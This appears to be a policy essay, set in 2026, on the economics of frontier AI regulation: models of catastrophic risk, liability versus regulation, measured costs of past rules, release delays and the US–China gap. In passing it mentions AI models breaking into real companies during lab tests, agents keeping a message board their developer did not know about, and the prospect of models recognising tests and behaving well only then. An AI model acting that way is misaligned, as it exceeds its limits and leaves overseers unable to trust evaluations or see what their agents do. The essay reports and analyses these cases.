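| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

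With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, but longer lives justify a great deal. Extra consumption adds little as well-being nears its upper limit, whereas a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of death. The case for speed is therefore stronger when it rests on medicine rather than economic growth. However, halving the death rate is a very strong assumption, since it means a life expectancy of 200 years instead of 100.

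Jones also points out that people will disagree about the gamble even if they agree on the odds. The poor gain more from extra consumption, so they have reason to accept more risk than the rich.

In the model, society can use the AI or refuse it, but it can't wait while researchers make it safer. This omission matters for regulation because testing rules are meant to allow that wait. Jones acknowledges this. An online extension of his work, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added decisions about pausing. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original program had missed the best solutions, and that some cases did call for a pause. The coding error is a reason not to rely heavily on any single number from models like these.

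### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) examined a question closer to actual policy, namely how much it is worth paying to make the technology safer if companies are going to build it anyway.

He starts with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP, mostly through lost economic activity, when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

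The amount worth spending also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction over a decade. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. This calculation places no value on future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

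Because nobody knows the true parameters, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs but zero in a third, mostly those where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Lowering the assumed baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to bring optimal spending down to zero.

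One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion, about 20,000 times CAISI's budget. Counting companies' own safety spending would narrow that gap, though surely not by much. Jones's result is good evidence that current spending is too low if the risk is anywhere near 1% and safety work is even moderately effective, but he assumed both conditions, so it is poor evidence that either holds. He also doesn't model how much money the field can absorb, and a few thousand researchers could not usefully spend $300 billion next year.

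His argument doesn't depend on unusual ethics. Shulman and Thornley reached a similar view in a chapter on longtermism, the position that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more to prevent catastrophes, and that following the longtermist argument would require sacrifices no democracy would accept.

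A duty to test and secure models is one way to make companies spend, though the spending itself is not regulation. Jones thinks the labs impose such large risks on others that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

### Waiting to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) build a model centered on learning. The economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If the disaster happens, the damage is proportional to how good the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back.

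Society doesn't know at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output it would get now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology, so the least dangerous sectors should switch first.

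Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors could not reverse. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

Counterintuitively, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A faster-improving technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up only a small part of them. The result reverses in any sector where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, and faster improvement is then a reason to adopt sooner. The case for slower adoption therefore depends on the harms being large, which people dispute about AI.

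Without regulation, companies in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For instance, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. The government could correct this by taxing each sector an amount equal to the expected damage it imposes on others, but it would need to know that damage for each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a cruder rule, barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, can still improve on no regulation.

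The June 2026 order superficially resembles that idea, since it gives a few users a powerful AI model before everyone else. But those early users are operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities, where a failure would do the most damage. In the economic model, such sectors would be the last to use the technology. The difference is defensible as long as the banks use the AI to find flaws in their systems and do not let it run them.

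Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that no tax will give all AI developers the right incentives, because developers hold different beliefs about how risky their models are and a regulator can't observe those beliefs. They prefer a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a model at once or must test it in a restricted setting, then uses the test results to decide whether the model is released or withdrawn. This is the best theoretical support for pre-release testing, but it requires a regulator with the power to block a release, which the voluntary scheme in the June order lacks.

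### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this "lab learning". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he gets a different answer by assuming instead that harms come to light only when people use AI in the real world, and that wider use reveals them sooner.

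A small example shows why this matters (the numbers are invented, but the structure is his). In each of two periods, AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4. The chance that it is harmful is 30%, and a gain in the second period counts for 90% of one today. A planner who considered only the first period would refuse AI, since the expected damage of 1.2 exceeds the benefit. But full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, so the planner can then keep it only if it is safe. The expected second-period gain is 0.9 × 70% × 1 = 0.63, which outweighs the first-period loss of 0.2, so the planner should adopt AI now to learn whether it is harmful.

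Now suppose nobody can undo the adoption. In the bad case the planner is stuck with the damage in the second period too, and the same bet has an expected loss of 0.38. Gans found that a planner who is only mildly pessimistic may still gain from a small trial. He set out how the chance to learn changes early adoption in each case:

| How society learns of harm | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
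|---|---|---|
| Through real-world use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In the lab, as time passes | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

The two papers therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both favor caution when a decision can't be reversed, even for an optimist. They disagree about how people find out about harm, which varies from one harm to the next.

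Gans wrote mainly about job losses, misinformation and similar effects that depend on how millions of people behave. A laboratory can't show what a chatbot does to a school system over five years, but it can reveal hacking ability. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 could do by testing them before general release, so Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is the better one for the danger that most worried the White House. It still needs a correction, because both models leave out any harm from laboratory testing, and in 2026 the laboratories' own tests led to break-ins at real companies, including Hugging Face.

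Reversibility also depends on how a company releases a model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone, but no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. By this reasoning, a government should be much more patient with hosted models than with open ones of equal ability, even though open models are harder to regulate. A hosted model can still do permanent harm before anyone switches it off, for example by stealing something or helping to build a weapon.

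In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for general readers, Gans (2024) accepted that some of AI's effects may be hard to reverse and proposed more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. This proposal still implies some rules, since someone has to keep the experiments small.

### When lawsuits are enough

A government could also write no safety rules and let victims sue. If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have an incentive to take any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that decide between the two approaches: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

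The first condition favors lawsuits because developers know their own models better than any agency does. That knowledge has limits, though, as OpenAI's ignorance of its agents' message board shows. Shavell pointed out another advantage in later work comparing liability with taxes: if injurers pay for the harm that happens, the state doesn't have to estimate expected harm in advance. This matters when nobody has a reliable estimate.

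Lawsuits fail on the second condition when the harm is catastrophic. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people treat any liability larger than their assets as if it equaled those assets. In the invented example, suppose the developer can pay at most $50 billion. The precautions cost $2 billion a year and cut the chance of a $500 billion loss by half a percentage point. They reduce society's expected losses by $2.5 billion, but save the developer only 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, so it won't take them. The developer would need at least $400 billion in assets for the threat of a lawsuit to make the precautions worthwhile.

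A few technology companies have stock market values above that, but those values are mostly guesses about future profits, and a company that had just caused a $500 billion disaster would have little profit to expect. The asbestos maker Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with more than 16,500 lawsuits against it, and the trust that took over its debts has paid later claimants about 5% of what they were due.

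One remedy, which Shavell (2005) analyzed, is to keep companies without enough assets out of dangerous businesses. Another is compulsory insurance. Under a 1957 law, owners of American nuclear plants share a pool of roughly $16 billion, which would cover about 3% of the hypothetical loss. Either remedy would help with medium-sized harms, though an asset requirement would also shut out careful small companies. The FRONTIER Act instead puts its heaviest duties on the richest developers. That makes sense if they build the most dangerous models, but it would place the fewest checks on the developers least able to pay for a disaster.

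The third condition is also weak for AI. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into didn't notice until Anthropic told them. A hospital that loses its systems to criminals may never learn which model they used. The fourth condition usually counts against regulation, because an agency has to supervise everyone while courts deal only with accidents. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so supervising them should cost little compared with the sums at stake.

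So liability looks adequate for a harm like the Hugging Face breach, where the victim is known, the damage is limited and OpenAI can pay. It is inadequate for the harms that dominate the debate about frontier models. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that combining liability with regulation is often best, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape paying, and each method partly makes up for the other's weakness. Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to that combination.

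### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, gave the best-known defense of waiting to regulate in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies, and that governments should deal with problems later, if they arise. He made an exception for cases where someone can make a compelling argument that an invention will do serious harm. The dispute over frontier AI is largely about whether the evidence of 2026 meets that standard and who has to prove it.

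One reason to wait is that early rules tend to target the wrong thing, as Biden's order did with its computing-power threshold. A rule can also stay in force after its purpose is gone, because companies that have paid to comply with it lose their interest in getting it repealed.

Waiting to regulate has the opposite defect. David Collingridge described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): governments can easily change a technology's course while it is young but don't know what to change, and by the time they know, change is expensive. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock start from the related "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law. They argue for going to great lengths to keep the government's options open in case AI transforms society.

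Some rules do keep options open. A duty to report incidents or submit to testing gives the government the information it would need before writing stricter rules, and Congress can set the duty to expire. The objection applies much more strongly to detailed technical standards and licensing, because they require knowledge that early regulators lack.

Another argument is that large companies will bend the rules to their advantage. George Stigler made the classic case in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their benefit. Compliance costs can favor large companies, since a $20 million program is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Vance made a short version of the same argument in his "Trojan horse" remark about AI executives.

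California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act address part of this problem with thresholds that spare small companies their heavier duties. These thresholds don't prevent the largest developers from influencing what the standards require, and an agency that needs frontier expertise will have to hire from the few companies that have it. But the alternative in 2026 was also subject to industry influence, since Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the Accord. Stigler's theory is a reason to prefer published rules to private requests, because competitors and courts can at least read a published rule.

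The last argument for waiting to regulate is that rules can delay the benefits of new models. Suppose a new model would be worth $100 billion a year to its users. Holding it back for a month would cost them about $8 billion, more than three times what the invented rule saves in a year. However, customers can usually keep using the previous model, so they lose only the improvement. If the improvement is worth $10 billion a year, a month's delay costs about $0.8 billion. A duty that delays releases therefore needs much better evidence than one that does not. How much delay real rules cause has to be estimated from studies of other industries.

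Delaying a benefit can do permanent harm, as when a cure comes a month after a patient dies. Jones's results suggest that such cases may be the strongest argument against caution. Advocates of caution often reply that a delayed benefit still arrives eventually, while irreversible harm is permanent. They are right about most software, but not about these cases.

### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

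All of these calculations need probabilities, and nobody has good estimates for the worst outcomes. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations under President Obama, has written about this problem from both sides. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against any possible harm. He argued that regulation creates its own risks, so the principle rules out both regulating and not regulating.

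Sunstein nevertheless defends a narrower kind of precaution. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he considers the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks this can be reasonable when the worst outcome is catastrophic, its probability is truly unknown, and avoiding it does not cost too much. He also values keeping options open when harm would be irreversible, much as an investor will pay for the right to decide later.

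A duty to isolate dangerous tests meets these conditions fairly well. It is cheap compared with training a model, and it guards against an event that has already happened on a small scale. A long national moratorium does not meet them, because it would be very expensive and could itself lead to catastrophe. If it let a hostile government gain a decisive lead, comparing worst cases would no longer favor a moratorium. Both sides of the American debate reason from worst cases, but they have different catastrophes in mind. Maximin can't settle that disagreement, so someone has to estimate the probability of each catastrophe, however roughly.

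### The quantities that decide the answer

- **The starting risk.** The invented rule pays if the yearly chance is 1% and can't pay if it is 0.1%, and METR's "low" could mean either.
- **The fall in risk from a particular rule.** This is the least studied number. Researchers could estimate it for some rules by replaying known incidents with the safeguard in place, as OpenAI did with its monitoring software after the Hugging Face breach.
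- **The size of the loss, and how fast it grows with capability.** The growth matters only relative to the growth in benefits.
- **The share of harm that people can undo.** It is higher for hosted models than for downloadable ones, and lower for deaths than for stolen data.
- **How much tests reveal before release.** If models learn to recognize tests and behave well in them, lab learning gets worse and waiting teaches less.
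- **What the developer could pay.** Above that sum, liability adds no further incentive.
- **The full cost of the rule, including delay.** Economists have measured this for drugs, privacy and other regulated fields, but hardly at all for frontier AI.
- **The share of the benefit that survives foreign competition.** In the invented example the original rule stops paying once models outside its reach undo more than a fifth of its effect, so the size of the American lead can decide the result without any change in the danger itself.

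## Studies of what regulation costs in innovation and delay

Most of the measured evidence on whether regulation reduces or delays innovation comes from European privacy law, French labor law and American drug approval. Economists have compared companies or products before and after a rule took effect, or companies just above and below the size at which it applies. The evidence for frontier AI is mostly forecasts. The main difficulty is judging how far findings about app makers or drug companies apply to a handful of very large AI developers.

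### Privacy law and small software companies

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. It applies to a two-person app studio as well as to Google, with fines of up to 4% of yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would lose 32% of the value they got from apps in the long run.

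That loss comes mainly from apps that nobody launched. The apps that left the store generally had few users, so few people missed them. But developers can't tell in advance which new apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps.

In a 2022 response from the University of Oxford, Kollnig and Binns attributed most of the disappearances to Google, which in 2018 was removing old and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps vanished on one day in late March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store saw no similar drop.

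This objection badly weakens the claim about apps that left. It weakens the claim about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues found that arrivals also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But arrivals had started falling on both stores before May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app boom may have been ending anyway. The law covered any app with European users, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison.

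The researchers also surveyed 650 German developers, and the results are cruder but harder to dismiss. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Some of the researchers received funding from the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which has no obvious stake in the findings.

Investors seem to have pulled back too. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States. It found 17.6% fewer European deals after the law took effect and 39.6% less money per deal, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. The later version published in *Marketing Science*, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found a 36% relative fall in investment,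 according to AdExchanger. It found the strongest effects among young companies, companies that relied on data and companies that sold to consumers.

These falls are relative to American investment, so they don't mean that European investment shrank by a third. If an investor backs a startup in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the European total falls and the American total rises, so the comparison counts the switch twice. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors led fewer European deals after the law, which is some evidence that they did retreat. The NET Institute, which funds research on network industries, supported Jia and Wagman for the 2018 paper, and a group called Data Catalyst also supported Wagman.

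Frontier developers have little in common with these startups. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), although California's SB 53 had applied since January. Investors were still willing to fund the company under the law, though we can't tell how much it could have raised without it. Broad laws do affect large companies in other ways. In 2023 Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU almost four months after the United States and Britain, because Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information first.

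The GDPR results are more relevant to rules on the many small companies that build products on top of frontier models. A law requiring each of them to assess and document its use of AI could well discourage new products in the same way.

### French companies with 49 employees

French companies become subject to additional labor rules when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A company with 48 employees that invents something successful may have to hire more people to make it, and so become subject to all of these rules.

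Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used patents to test whether rules that take effect at 50 employees discourage invention. The share of companies that innovated dropped sharply just below that threshold. Companies generally innovated more when foreign demand for their products rose, but those with just under 50 employees responded much less. In their model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which lowers yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

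The rules discouraged only incremental patents, because a company that expects a breakthrough has enough to gain to cross the threshold anyway. This part of the result is not settled, since an earlier study by Griffith and Macartney found the opposite pattern when it compared multinationals' subsidiaries in different countries. Public research bodies in Britain and France and foundations including Sloan and Schmidt Sciences funded the work of Aghion and colleagues. The 5.7% figure excludes any benefits to workers from the rules.

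The French case suggests that thresholds, which most American frontier bills use, can discourage growth. A company near the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold is unlikely to turn down growth to avoid more oversight, but the threshold for yearly audits is more worrying. Suppose a company had spent $1 billion on AI over three years and took in $51 million, just enough to be covered. If the audit and the safety framework cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), that would equal a fifth of the company's revenue, though only about 3% of its yearly AI spending. Congress could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

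### Drug approval after 1962

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost of the 1962 drug amendments, which required proof that a new drug works. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021), he found that the number of new drugs fell from 41 a year to 16, and that consumers lost about as much as they would have from a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions. He also found that ineffective drugs, which the amendments were meant to keep off the market, had been only a small part of it before 1962 and were no rarer afterwards.

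Peltzman used earlier market trends to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to regulation. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that other things had changed at the same time. Researchers may already have made the easy discoveries, and thalidomide had made doctors and drug companies more cautious. Better science had also made safety testing more thorough and more expensive.

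To separate these causes, they compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same science and the same scare but did not need formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. On that rough comparison, American rules doubled the cost of a new drug, and worldwide causes account for the rest of the increase. Their more careful estimates were that the rules multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total rise.

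So Peltzman probably exaggerated the effect, but it was still very large. Grabowski and colleagues, funded by the National Science Foundation, chose assumptions that, if wrong, would understate the cost of regulation. Britain had also tightened its own rules somewhat in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American standards. But the study measures the cost of developing drugs, not the value of knowing that they work.

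Much of the burden was delay. The Food and Drug Administration's average approval time for a new drug rose from about seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Mulligan notes that a 1992 law, which let the agency charge companies fees in return for meeting deadlines, seems to have shortened approval times. A 2012 law introduced fees for generic drugs, but the median wait rose from 32 months to 42 over the next three years. Mulligan served as chief economist of Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, and a University of Chicago initiative on choice and competition in healthcare funded his work.

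This is the best evidence against licensing AI models, because a licensing law like the MONITOR Act would similarly require approval before every release. It also suggests that the delay and lost innovation depend heavily on who does the approving. At CAISI, which is now short of money and staff, a queue would be likely.

Drugs are an imperfect comparison for AI models. Testing a model's hacking ability takes days or weeks, whereas drug trials take years. But a drug can earn money for a decade or more after approval, while a frontier model may lead the market for only a few months. If a better model will replace it in six months, a two-month wait for approval uses up a third of that time.

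### Forecasts for AI rules

The best-known dispute over the cost of AI rules concerns the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, which proposed the law, paid a team led by Andrea Renda to produce *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021). The team estimated that compliance would add about €29,000, or 17%, to the cost of a €170,000 "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. A company without a quality management system would also need to spend roughly €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

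Later that year the Center for Data Innovation published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, which estimated the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted almost 20% less investment in AI. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Renda and two colleagues replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of AI systems, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. Their objection seems right, since a careful company would test and document such a system anyway, but the Commission had proposed the act and so had a reason to want a low estimate.

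Neither estimate is much use for judging what regulation costs frontier developers, because both date from 2021 and European legislators added the duties for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT came out.

The same foundation's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) estimated that state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. The trillion-dollar figure sometimes comes up in arguments about a "patchwork" of state laws. It assumes that every state legislates, and it leaves out the benefits of privacy. Privacy laws also affect the many businesses that hold customer data, while the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois affect only a few developers. Those three laws resemble one another, so a company that has written a safety framework for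 California can reuse most of it for New York, and complying with a second law should cost much less than complying with the first.

No one seems to have published a measurement of what SB 53 has cost any developer. As a rough calculation, suppose a company hires 100 people to test models, write reports and deal with auditors, at $1 million each including computing (again, invented figures). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, the $100 million bill would be about 0.2% of a year's revenue. It would have to be many times larger to noticeably affect what the company could spend on research.

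The companies' behavior also suggests that the laws impose only a small burden. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, and the state laws mostly copy existing practice. An endorsement is only modest evidence that a law's burden is small, though, because the law may also hold back the company's competitors.

None of these figures includes delay, which could easily cost more than the paperwork.

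### What thirteen days cost OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue puts an upper limit on what it lost by withholding GPT-5.6 from the public between June 26 and July 9. The company has not published an estimate of the loss.

The Straits Times reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, which is about $109 million a day. At that rate, it would have lost $1.4 billion if it had sold nothing for 13 days. This is a generous upper bound. Most of the preview fell in early July, but some fell in the second quarter, when revenue was only $6.7 billion (see SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026)).

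The true loss was much smaller, because OpenAI kept selling its older models and subscriptions throughout. It lost only the extra revenue that GPT-5.6 would have brought in. Revenue grew by $3.3 billion between the two quarters. If all of that growth came from GPT-5.6, the model brought in about $39 million for each of the 84 days it was on general sale in the third quarter, and 13 more days would have added about $510 million.

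| Assumption | Revenue lost in 13 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI sold nothing | $1.4 billion |
| GPT-5.6 produced all the growth in the third quarter | $510 million |
| GPT-5.6 produced a third of the growth (an invented share) | $170 million |

The last row is probably closest. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, credited the strong July to GPT-5.6 together with the ChatGPT Work agent and the coding tool Codex. Some customers will have bought two weeks later instead. Few can have switched to Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5, in the first days of the preview, because it was off the market until July 1. Revenue also overstates the loss, since OpenAI has to pay for the computing each sale uses. OpenAI might also have run a short preview without the request.

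The same method gives an upper bound of about $2.3 billion for the 18 days the government kept Fable 5 from the public. This too is far above the likely loss, because Fable was brand new and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Delay also harms customers, and that harm doesn't appear in a developer's accounts. The closest thing to a measurement of it comes from Italy, where the privacy regulator caused ChatGPT to go offline for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around the block increased. Their larger follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced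 programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones got slower at routine tasks. People rely on AI much more now, so a complete shutdown would do more harm. But the delay of GPT-5.6 was milder than the Italian ban because customers still had the previous model.

By the break-even test, a delay that costs $500 million is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a $500 billion attack by a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI never listed the changes it made, so whether this delay cut the risk by that much is unknown.

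### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can also delay a model before training it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei had argued in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

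The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay, and its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is probably so small because other companies would keep training and Anthropic would continue its smaller experiments.

This estimate gives little support to either opponents or supporters of such delays. If useful capabilities arrive on much the same schedule as dangerous ones, the public loses only two or three days of medical and scientific progress. But a few extra days don't make the world much safer either, so any real safety benefit would have to come from what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better security for its models' weights, for instance, would be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date.

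Anthropic could lose more than the public does, because competitors may get ahead while it waits. Its investors didn't seem worried. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

A wait repeated for every new model has a larger effect than a single delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of 14 and 60 days in the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait postponed it by 126 days. The effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the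 previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These forecasts depend on a model of AI speeding up AI research, which nobody has been able to check against events. Lifland, one of the forecasters, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible and thinks many years of slower progress are necessary. The finding that short delays achieve little supports the case for long ones, but someone who opposes all delay could also cite it.

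### Which rules are expensive

The evidence that regulation reduces innovation or causes delay is strongest for broad rules that small companies can't avoid and for approval systems with long tests or queues. It is thinnest for the duties that Congress and the states have mostly been considering for frontier developers.

| Kind of AI rule | Closest measured case | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on every company that builds or uses AI | GDPR | High, mainly for small and new companies |
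| Duties that begin abruptly at a certain size | French labor rules | Moderate, mainly for companies just below the threshold |
| Approval before every release | 1962 drug amendments | High if testing is slow or the agency lacks staff |
| A staged release of about two weeks | GPT-5.6 | Under $1.4 billion per release, probably far less |
| Reporting, audits and secure testing for the largest developers | None | Probably low, but untested |

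The last row may stay untested for some time. Janßen and colleagues had millions of apps to study, while SB 53's heaviest duties fall on a handful of companies that differ in many ways. If one of them slows down after a law takes effect, no statistical method can reliably separate the law's effect from that of a failed training run or a chip shortage. Regulators could get better evidence by asking each developer to record how much staff time a rule takes and how many days it delays each release. New York could start doing this when the RAISE Act takes effect.

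## The race with China: does speed outweigh oversight?

Even a rule that costs American companies little could be a mistake if it let China overtake them. Trump used the race with China to justify deregulation in 2025 and was still doing so in September 2026. He told reporters that people who wanted to slow AI down were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

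The full argument is that the American lead is small, rules would slow American companies, China would not slow down too, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of going fast. The race counts against a rule only if all four claims are true.

Trump and his allies disagree about the size of the US lead over China. Trump thinks it is large, while Speaker Johnson fears that the country will "lose our edge", and Sacks objected to the June release limits on similar grounds. A large lead would make a delay less risky, so Trump's view of the lead weakens his case against delay.

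### How big the lead is

Published estimates of America's lead over China in AI for 2026 range from almost nothing to eight months. Stanford University's AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March, compared with between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026).

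The lead looks larger when measured in months. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The percentage gaps between Chinese and American models look small partly because good models get nearly full marks on many tests. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, solved 97.8% of one set of school mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 98.7%. But on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

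CAISI reduces this problem by estimating each model's ability together with each task's difficulty, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. In the April tests, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

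Estimates of the American lead also depend on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI included private tasks, which developers are less likely to have trained on, and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. As an American agency, CAISI may have a reason to find an American lead, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check its setup.

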